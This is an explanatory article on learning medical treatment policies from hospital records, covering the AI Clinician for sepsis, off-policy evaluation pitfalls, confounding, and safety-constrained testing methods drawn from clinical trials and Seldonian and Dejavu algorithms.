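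Much of this research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fluids can restore the blood supply to organs, but too much may do harm. Nobody knows exactly how much fluid a particular patient needs or when to start vasopressors, so practice varies widely, which allows a learning algorithm to compare different treatment decisions.

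### From hospital records to a policy

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They built a Markov decision process from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

| Element | Definition in the AI Clinician |
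|---|---|
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis |
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, plus two end states for death and discharge |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of fluid volume and vasopressor dose, with five levels of each |
| Reward | +100 at the end if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and nothing before that |
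| Discount factor | 0.99 |

The AI Clinician's developers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients in one state who received a given treatment moved to each of the other states. They then solved the Bellman equation to find the treatment with the highest expected return in every state. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a second database, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

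As a precaution, the algorithm ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. But if the true survival rate after a treatment is 55%, all five of five patients will still survive about one time in twenty. An algorithm that picks the best of up to 25 treatments in each of 750 states will often pick one that did well only by chance.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Before anyone uses such a policy on patients, researchers want to know how well it would do. Estimating this from data produced by a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. The classic method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the records in which the treatment was most like what the new policy would have chosen.

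The probability of a whole patient record under a policy π is the product, over all steps, of π(aₜ | sₜ), the probability of the treatment, and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the patient's response. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when one record's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the behaviour policy π_b. What remains is the record's weight:

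w = π_new(a₀ | s₀)/π_b(a₀ | s₀) × π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁) × … , with one factor per decision.

If Rᵢ is the return of record i, the estimated value of the new policy is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ.

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20% of patients in a given clinical state, and the new policy always gives it in that state. Each high-dose patient then has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of zero, so the high-dose patients represent all patients in that state. This weighting does not require a model of the disease.

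The estimates are correct on average, but when a stay involves many decisions, no single estimate is useful. Suppose there are 20 decisions, and at each one the clinicians chose the new policy's action half the time. The chance that a record matches the new policy throughout is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and a matching record has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. In a database of 17,083 stays, the chance of finding any match is 1.6%. If there is no match, the estimate is zero. If there is one match and that patient survived, the estimate is about 6,100 on a scale that ends at 100.

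Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which keeps the estimate on the scale. But if only one record matches, the estimate is simply that patient's outcome. Researchers therefore also report the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of records that contribute. If nine records have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 1.2.

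Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version and softened the new policy, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1%. This keeps every record's weight above zero. But in the example with 20 decisions, a single disagreement still cuts a record's weight by a factor of 99, and the effective sample size is about one for every 700,000 records.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) show that high scores can be misleading. They trained many policies on 18,377 intensive-care stays from the same Boston hospital. On their scale, 100 means that every patient survives, and the clinicians scored 94.09. The policies' estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and lower when it was larger. One policy selected for final testing scored 96.88 with an effective sample size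 of 2.19, so its estimated advantage over the clinicians was based on the equivalent of about two patients.

The main alternative is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the return that follows each action if the new policy makes every later decision:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π_new(s′)) ].

This avoids multiplying weights. But where the new policy chooses a treatment that rarely appears in the records, the model has to extrapolate, and its output doesn't show how many patients, if any, it is based on.

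All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, that clinicians sometimes chose what the new policy would choose, and that the records list events in the order they happened.

### The AI Clinician's score and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model, the AI Clinician, and, following work on high-confidence policy improvement, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions in 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'.

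Roughly converting the two values into survival rates shows how large that difference is. A stay lasted about 14 steps on average in the Boston records, and discounting at 0.99 shrinks a final reward of 100 to about 88 over that time. For stays of that length, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to 82% survival, close to the 84% observed in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to 98%. To reach that rate, better dosing of two standard treatments would have to prevent nine in ten deaths, in a disease for which, as the paper notes, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

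The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. This is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it seems, because the matched patients include those who needed no vasopressor and got none, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

In early 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the Artificial Intelligence Clinician, reporting that in most of their runs a policy that never gave any drug scored higher than the clinicians. They also objected that four-hour steps are too coarse to capture a rapid drop in blood pressure. Replying in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.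 They conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a trade-off with the available data.

They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to importance sampling, which discards every patient who received a drug and so scores the policy on only the healthiest patients. That is probably correct, but importance sampling is supposed to adjust for this difference. If the states captured how ill patients were, and if some very ill patients had gone untreated, those few would carry large weights and lower the score. The high score therefore suggests that at least one of these conditions was not met.

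Komorowski and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This shows that it was not effectively a no-drug policy, but the same failure could still inflate its score in other ways. They also reported that their model, when it simulated the doctors' own policy, predicted a mortality of 22.47% against an actual 22.5%, but this checks the model only where data are plentiful.

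They agreed that the system was far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. The field has moved slowly since then. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from existing healthcare data. Only three tested their policies in a prospective trial on people, and 45 used only retrospective evaluation.

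### When the record omits the reason for a treatment

A confounder can make a harmful policy look excellent, however many patients the database contains. Suppose half of the patients in one recorded state are severely ill, which doctors notice at the bedside but do not write down. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% among the severely ill patients and leaves it at 95% among the others. Doctors give it to 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the others.

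In the records, 63.5% of patients who got the drug survived, compared with 90.5% of those who did not. Importance sampling gives every untreated patient the same weight because they all appear to be in the same state. It therefore estimates that never giving the drug would raise survival from the current 77% to 90.5%. This policy would actually lower survival to 72.5%, and more records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

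End-of-life care is a real example of this problem. When doctors and families decide to stop life-sustaining treatment, vasopressor doses fall while the patient gets worse. The AI Clinician's designers tried to remove these patients by excluding anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. Such a rule can identify only some of these patients, because many databases do not label the decision itself.

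In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for traces of it in two agents trained on the Boston data. One agent learned to imitate the doctors' doses and received their earlier doses as input. The other did not receive earlier doses, and its training gave less weight to common actions and lowered the estimated value of actions missing from the records. Ren and Liao then changed only the lactate level in real patients' data. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment as it rises.

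The second agent increased treatment steadily, by about 10% over the lactate range. The imitating agent reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly reversed the reduction at extreme values. Yet the imitating agent scored better on the standard tests, with a far smaller error in predicting the doctors' doses and an estimated value of 65.3, against 63.4 for the second agent.

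Ren and Liao attribute the reduction to end-of-life care. This explanation fits the pattern, but they could not confirm it without labels. They ran this part of the audit on only one training run of each agent, and the agents differed in several ways. Raising lactate while holding everything else fixed may also produce combinations of values that no real patient has. The audit is stronger evidence that standard scores can miss dangerous behaviour than that end-of-life care caused the behaviour.

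A confounder can distort results even when it is recorded in the data. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients and based the main analysis on the 44,894 admitted after 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of blood-thinning drugs and statins at two points in the hospital stay. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

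With a penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that an unrecorded factor could account for this gain only if it had extremely strong links with both treatment and outcome. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. When the deterioration penalty was corrected in the same way, the gain fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With outcomes after one year, the correction turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

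Rhee concludes that the original reward had measured how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well treatment worked. But subtracting an amount fixed before treatment should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The drop therefore probably reflects errors in the value model, which had counted differences due to severity as effects of treatment. Part of the drop may also come from the corrected reward leaving out separate terms for death and for near-complete recovery. Either way, a positive result that disappears under this correction was not reliable.

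The gain of 0.0101 was also tiny from the start, at about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients (one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units). Researchers with very large databases can easily find effects that are statistically significant but clinically irrelevant.

### Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Overlap means that the behaviour policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. The most common treatment in the stroke registry went to 59% of patients and the rarest to 1.7%. Even with two decisions per patient, the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the number of records.

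*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much the missing outcomes matter in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from the Boston records so that anyone could test treatment policies. The environment has 713 states and 25 actions, but only 13% of the state-action pairs occurred more than 20 times in the records, so the builders had to assume what happens after the rest. By default, a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments in the same state. Users can instead choose a rule under which every rare treatment kills the patient.

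No outcome is worse than death, so the second rule gives a lower bound L on a policy's survival rate. If p is the probability that the policy uses a rare treatment at least once during a stay, the true rate lies between L and L + p. It equals L + p if every patient who receives a rare treatment survives.

| Policy | Rare treatments kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments save |
|---|---|---|---|
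| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A learned policy with no hard limit | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random appears to work as well as an intensive-care team's choices. This result is plainly a product of the rule, and ranking policies by that rule would hide the problem. Among comparisons in which at least one policy might use a rare treatment, the data settled only 6.6% without further assumptions. Assuming that rare treatments are never better than the common ones they replace raises the share to 46.3%, but half of the additional conclusions fail if rare treatments have just 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit.

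The wide interval for the clinicians is partly artificial, because the benchmark lost their patients' real survival rate when it discarded the outcomes of rare treatments. The hospital's records contain that rate, but no such record exists for a new policy.

### When events appear in the wrong order

Nurses and doctors act when something happens, which may be twice in ten minutes or not at all for six hours. Most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps, so researchers usually group the data into intervals of equal length. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data in a similar way.

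Suppose a patient's records are divided into intervals from eight to noon and from noon to four. The patient's blood sugar jumps at one o'clock, and a nurse increases the insulin at twenty past. Researchers commonly pair each treatment with the measurements from the previous interval, so that the agent cannot learn from readings taken after the treatment began. The insulin increase then appears to be a response to the morning's normal blood sugar, and the jump appears to result from the insulin. Frost and colleagues examined insulin infusions in intensive care and found this reversal in over 70% of the cases where a reading and the adjustment that followed it fell within the same interval. Averaging readings also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

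To test whether this matters for treatment, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. A trained agent played the clinician and treated 30 virtual patients at irregular times. The researchers then trained three algorithms on the original data and on resampled copies, and had the resulting policies treat the virtual patients.

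Policies trained on four-hour intervals did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original data, and all of them did worse than the simulated clinician. Fitted Q-evaluation on the resampled data did not detect this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The effect may be smaller in real hospitals, because decision times in the simulator were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. But the overestimates are worrying, because hospitals would use this kind of evaluation to decide whether to trial a policy.

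Shorter time steps help only partly. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients and found that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and generally scored best. But of the 16 policies from their more reliable training method, only one had a confidence interval entirely above the clinicians' score, and it exceeded that score by 0.03. All of these scores came from resampled data, where the evaluation may contain the same errors as the policy.

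Shorter steps improve the timing, but they also mean more decisions per stay, which reduces overlap and worsens the problem with importance weights. When Sun and Tang evaluated those 16 policies, the effective sample size was above 300 on eight-hour data and at most 50 on one-hour data.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using an algorithm that accounts for them. If τ is the time until the next decision, the learner discounts future rewards by γ^τ instead of γ. This works only if the recorded times are correct. The AI Clinician's data listed laboratory results under the time staff took the sample, so the system could use some results before any doctor could have seen them.

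### What caution costs

The usual way to handle missing overlap is to keep the learned policy close to what clinicians did. Some algorithms exclude actions that clinicians rarely took. Others, called pessimistic algorithms, subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value when there are few data on it.

For example, suppose 900 patients received a standard dose and 80% survived, while 25 received a higher dose and 22 of them (88%) survived. A learner that subtracts two standard errors from each survival rate gets 77% for the standard dose and 75% for the higher one, so it keeps the standard dose. If the higher dose is in fact better by eight percentage points, eight more patients in every hundred die as a result. Because patients no longer receive the higher dose, there are no new data to correct the error.

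Benchmarks like ICU-Sepsis cannot measure what a policy loses by avoiding rare treatments. One of ICU-Sepsis's rules makes rare treatments fatal, and the other gives them the average effect of the common treatments, which is never better than the effect of the best one. Alif and colleagues prove that under both rules, the best policy that uses only common treatments is also the best policy overall. Avoiding rare treatments therefore appears to lose nothing, whatever they would do for real patients.

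Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off adjustable in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They train a language model to imitate clinicians' doses, draw several candidate doses from it and use a separate value model to select one. Drawing more candidates allows the policy to move further from what clinicians do. Using only past records, they estimate that the policy's value exceeds the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

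Even small departures from the clinicians' choices compound over a long stay. Choosing the better of two candidates can at most double an action's probability, but over 20 decisions the weight can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million, as before. Pei and colleagues accordingly note that drawing candidates from the imitation model does not guarantee enough data on every action the policy selects.

Pessimism also protects only against actions that are rare in the data. In the example with the unrecorded illness, half of all patients went without the drug, so a pessimistic learner would have ample data on withholding it and would recommend doing so. One of the algorithms in Frost and colleagues' experiment was pessimistic, and it still did worse than the simulated clinician when trained on four-hour intervals.

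Researchers can also report bounds instead of a single estimate, but valid bounds are often too wide to show which policy is better. Alif and colleagues tested bounds that also allow for chance variation in the common treatments, using a simulator and 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays. The bounds covered at least 94% of the possible range of values and could not rank any pair of policies. Narrower intervals that ignored this variation ranked many pairs, but about one ranking in ten was wrong.

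Audits against guidelines, such as Ren and Liao's, can catch behaviour that no doctor would accept. They are less suited to finding improvements, because a policy that discovered something better than the guidelines would fail the audit. Medicine has had such cases, including trials cited by Komorowski and colleagues in which treatments that improved short-term measures, such as blood pressure or oxygen levels, worsened survival. Audits are most useful where the evidence for a guideline is strong, but a policy also has the least to discover there. Ren and Liao regard passing an audit as necessary but not sufficient, and want clinical testing before any use on patients.

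When doctors disagree more about treatment, a learned policy has more room to improve on their choices and more data on each option. More than 80% of the stroke patients with an irregular heartbeat in Rhee's main group already received the recommended type of drug, which left little to improve and few patients on other treatments to learn from. Disagreement helps only if it comes from habit or chance. If doctors disagree because they see different things in their patients, the comparison between treatments is confounded again.

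### Logs from a known policy

Other uses of offline learning can avoid some of these problems. Suppose the delivery robot's old controller chose routes at random, taking the pavement on 95% of trips and the car park on 5%, and logged these probabilities. No unrecorded factor can have influenced the choice. Heavy traffic still affects how a trip ends, but it cannot make car-park trips look safer than they are, because the controller was no more likely to choose the car park on quiet days. The weights can also be calculated exactly from the logged probabilities, whereas medical researchers have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment.

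This advantage disappears if people can intervene. An operator who watches the camera and steers the robot away from the car park whenever it looks crowded is acting on information missing from the log, as a doctor at the bedside does. The log will then show few accidents in the car park, and a new policy that learns from it may send the robot there on crowded days. To prevent this, the company has to record each intervention and what the operator saw.

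But knowing the old policy does not create overlap. If the old policy chose the car park 5% of the time, each such choice multiplies a trip's weight by 20. Evaluating a new policy that makes this choice at four places on one trip then depends on records with a weight of 160,000. The company could randomise more often to get better data, but every extra trip through the car park exposes pedestrians to the danger it wants to measure.

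## Clinical trial rules for trying out a new policy

Drug developers face the same problem as the delivery company, because they can learn what a new drug does to people only by giving it to people. They limit the harm by starting with very few people and exposing more only if the earlier results are good enough. A phase I trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, since even a large trial can miss very rare ones.

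For each stage of a clinical trial, researchers decide in advance which results would make them stop. These rules assume that the last patient gets the same treatment as the first, but a policy that keeps learning changes during the trial.

### The 3+3 rule

Phase I trials of cancer drugs have long used a simple procedure for raising the dose. Three patients take a low dose. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three take the next higher dose. If exactly one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers raise the dose only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients at one dose have serious side effects, the researchers stop raising it and recommend the next lower dose.

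If a dose seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

If a dose harms each patient with probability p = 0.3, the first three patients all avoid harm with probability 0.343. The probability that exactly one of them is harmed and the next three all avoid harm is 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.151. The trial therefore moves past this dose about 49% of the time.

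| True rate of serious side effects | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving to a higher dose | 91% | 71% | 49% | 23% | 8% |

The rule needs no computer, and nobody takes a high dose before others have tried the lower ones. But six patients are too few to distinguish a 20% toxicity rate from a 30% rate. A trial that reaches a dose with a 20% toxicity rate also has a 29% chance of stopping there, which may leave later patients with a dose too weak to help them.

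### Models that limit overdosing

The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, uses the results from all doses to update a curve that links dose to harm. The next patient takes the dose whose estimated rate of harm is closest to a target. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, use a curve with a single unknown number a:

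pₖ = sₖᵃ,

where pₖ is the rate of harm at dose k and sₖ is a starting value for that dose. Suppose the starting values for three neighbouring doses are 12%, 20% and 30%. If 40% of patients on the middle dose suffer harm, a falls from 1 to 0.57. The estimates for the other two doses then rise to 30% and 50%, even if nobody has taken them yet.

The dose closest to the target may still lie above it. A later design, escalation with overdose control, chooses the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the target is below a cap, often 25%. If one of six patients at the current dose has had a serious side effect, and every rate of harm seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate exceeds a 30% target is 33%. The 3+3 rule would raise the dose, but overdose control with a 25% cap would reject even the current one. In practice, the calculation also uses results from other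 doses.

Safe-exploration algorithms similarly keep a list of actions that appear safe and search it for the best one. SEEDA, an algorithm proposed by Shen and colleagues, first tries every dose once. After each result, it updates its estimate of a and lists the doses that may be within the limit on harm. It then picks the listed dose with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit, which is the observed benefit plus a bonus for doses that few patients have taken.

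The list is less cautious than that description suggests. Before checking each dose, SEEDA adds a margin for uncertainty to the parameter a, which lowers the estimated rate of harm. A dose therefore stays on the list until there is strong evidence against it. Overdose control is more cautious, because it excludes a dose until there is strong enough evidence that the dose is safe.

Shen and colleagues simulated trials of 900 patients with six doses, whose true rates of harm were 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. The limit on the rate of harm was 35%, so the two highest doses were unsafe. The benefit stopped growing at the third dose.

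| Design | Patients given an unsafe dose | Trials that recommended an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 17% | 4% |
| SEEDA, adapted to benefits that level off | 16% | 0% |
| 3+3 | 23% | 68% |
| Continual reassessment | 63% | 66% |
| A standard algorithm with no limit on harm during the trial | 45% | 3% |

The older designs are probably better than they look here. Continual reassessment usually aims for the dose nearest the target, so with a target of 35% it would favor a dose at 45% over one at 20%. An ordinary 3+3 trial with six doses would end after at most 36 patients and, by the formula above, recommend an unsafe dose only about 13% of the time, so the version in the simulation must have worked differently.

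SEEDA's 17% amounts to about 155 patients per trial. The algorithm can still meet its safety constraint, because the constraint limits only the average rate of harm across all patients, which was about 20%. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe doses stays below a fixed bound however long the trial runs, but this offers little reassurance in a small trial. If 30 patients took part in groups of three, the first round alone would put six of them on unsafe doses.

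### Testing a policy before anyone is exposed to it

Drug doses have a natural order, so a clinical trial can start with the lowest. Two policies for a delivery robot may differ in millions of network weights, and nobody can say which one corresponds to the lower dose. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) instead test a new policy on data collected using the current policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm accepts a policy that performs below that minimum with probability at most δ.

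The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test. It then uses importance sampling on the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the required minimum, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the current policy stays in use.

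Keeping the two sets apart prevents the algorithm from choosing a candidate that passes by luck. If it tested two candidates on the same data with an error rate of 5% each, the chance of accepting a bad one could reach 10%, and a real search compares far more than two candidates.

The most rigorous version needed 900 episodes to improve a policy for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. Versions that relied on a statistical approximation needed as few as 50. In the experiments, at most 0.6% of the accepted policies were bad, compared with the permitted 5%. All versions assume that the future resembles the past, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't.

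Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method in 2019 to any harm that the user can measure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. If D is the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns and g a measure of harm with zero as the acceptable limit, the algorithm must satisfy

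P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user can set a separate constraint for each kind of harm. The probability is over the data that the algorithm receives, so a δ of 5% limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, but does not directly limit how often patients come to harm under an acceptable one.

### The insulin experiment

The 2019 paper tested this on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the patient calculates a dose:

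dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

A doctor chooses two numbers, CF and CR, for each patient, and smaller values mean more insulin. Suppose someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate when their blood glucose is 60 mg/dL above the target. The dose is 10.8 units with CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, and 13.1 units with CF = 10 and CR = 8.5. In the simulated patient, the first pair was nearly ideal and the second often caused hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

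*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up in detail. The doctor specifies a range for each number, and the patient uses a random pair from those ranges each day. The algorithm can replace the ranges with one of 27 narrower sets only if a test shows with 95% confidence that hypoglycaemia will not increase. Because there are only 27 candidates, all fixed in advance, the algorithm tests them all on the same data and divides the 5% error rate among the tests. The comparison algorithm is almost identical but has no such constraint, although its reward function does penalise low blood sugar.

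The Seldonian algorithm never increased hypoglycaemia in any of 200 simulated trials, while the comparison algorithm often did. The comparison algorithm became safe in about 95% of trials once it had roughly 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm began to change the treatment regularly after 100 to 150 days, so the guarantee delayed changes to the patient's treatment by about one to three months.

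This is a good result for so little data, but all the data came from one virtual adult. The algorithm also used a simulation of a similar patient to make its estimates less noisy. Without the simulation, it sometimes accepted harmful changes, though in well under 5% of cases. The constraint compares each new policy with the doctor's original ranges, which already caused some hypoglycaemia, so passing the test only means that the patient is no worse off on average than under those ranges.

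### Looking at the results more than once

A trial may last for years, and researchers have to check along the way whether the treatment is killing people. These checks are called interim analyses, and each one that tests for an effect adds another chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If the researchers repeat the test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the error rate rises to 14%. With ten tests, it rises to 19%.

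Sequential designs correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Another option is to require overwhelming evidence at the early looks and use a threshold of almost 5% at the last. Researchers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare success.

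In many large trials, an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians examines the interim results. The board can see which group is doing better, while the people running the trial cannot, and it can recommend stopping the trial. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing two drugs early after such a review. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo.

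A robot company could set up a similar board to review collision records. The board would need access to the data without going through the team that trains the policy, and the authority to use a kill switch or restore an earlier version of the policy.

For a learning policy, the costly error is to approve an unsafe update. Developers can watch the data arrive every minute, so they need a test that stays valid at any number of looks. One such test works like a gambler who bets that the policy is safe. Let Y be the cost of an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the permitted average. The gambler starts with a capital K of 1, and after each episode

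K_new = K_old × (1 + λ(m − Y)),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the episode. If the policy's true average cost is m or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make money. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. A developer who accepts a 5% error rate can therefore check after every episode and approve the policy as soon as the capital reaches 20. With m = 0.2 and λ = 1, this takes 17 episodes in a row without any cost, while a single episode with the maximum cost wipes out 80% of the capital.

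### A guarantee that covers every update

Besides looking repeatedly at one policy, a learning system may test one new policy after another, and each test adds a chance of accepting a bad one. The 2015 paper included a version that repeats its test indefinitely, and originally stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k tests. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

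*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that limits the error over an unlimited number of updates. A trusted policy runs in the real world while a new candidate trains in a simulator. The developers then freeze the candidate and use importance sampling on the trusted policy's records to estimate the cost the candidate would have incurred. They apply the betting test to these estimates as new records arrive. If the candidate passes, it becomes the trusted policy and the next test starts with new data. If it fails, the old policy stays in place and the developers can test the next candidate on the same records.

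Dejavu has a fixed error allowance for its whole lifetime, which it releases in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These never add up to more than the whole allowance, however many tests there are. When a test succeeds, its allowance carries over to the next, so a series of good updates doesn't use up the total. Later shares are small, but the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error allowance for the test. If each test used only its own share, the eleventh would have 1/132 of the total and need roughly 2.3 times as much data as the first, other things being equal.

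In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe. Dejavu therefore guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no policy it ever deploys has an expected cost above the limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail or need more data, but it does not weaken this guarantee. The limit applies to the average discounted cost, so single episodes can still exceed it.

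The proof requires that the records used to test a candidate policy play no part in training or selecting it. It also assumes that episodes are independent, that the real environment does not change, and that the importance weights never exceed a known maximum. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on running under a speed limit, navigating among hazards and crossing an icy grid. A simulation with different physics, such as stronger motors, stood in for the real world.

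Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved its starting policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

The assumption about the weights did not hold exactly. The experiments cut every weight above about 2.7, which can make a candidate's estimated cost too low. The average weight should be 1, but after the cuts it was 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 in navigation and 0.80 in running. If the 20% loss in running were spread evenly over each episode, the paper's worst-case bound would allow the estimate to be 20 below the true cost, against a limit of 5. Separate test episodes suggest the real error was much smaller, but the formal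 guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

Dejavu also needs a lot of data. In the running task it used 9.57 million steps on average, or nearly 10,000 full episodes. A fleet that makes 500 deliveries a day would collect that many episodes in about three weeks, but few hospitals treat 10,000 sepsis patients in a year.

The fourth method in the comparison uses no real data for its guarantee. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy in many simulators with slightly different physics and adds a penalty wherever their predictions of what happens next differ. The paper proves that the policy will be safe in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors, and it reports safe behaviour on two real robots. But the simulators may all make the same wrong prediction, for example if none of them contains rental scooters. Relying on this guarantee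 alone would be like moving a drug straight from animal studies to general use. Tangri and Calliess found SPiDR safe on all three tasks, though they had tuned its penalty using trial runs in the real environment.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a new policy completes n trips without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

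p = 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a policy completes n trips without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 500 such trips, the limit is 0.6%, six times the collision rate of the short cut through the car park. The company needs 3,000 trips without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and three million to show that it is below one in a million.

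By the same rule, no harmful changes in 200 simulated trials means that the Seldonian algorithm's error rate for that patient, with a given amount of data, is probably below 1.5%. Even no failures in 20 runs would only show that the failure rate is below about 14%, so Dejavu's 20-run experiments could not confirm its 10% guarantee on any single task.

### When the treatment keeps changing

Dose escalation works if harm grows smoothly with dose, so that mild side effects give warning of severe ones. Even drugs do not always behave this way. A 2016 French trial of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474 gave increasing doses to successive groups of healthy volunteers. A group that took 20 milligrams a day for ten days had no serious side effects. In the next group, which took 50 milligrams a day, one man went to hospital on the fifth day and later died.

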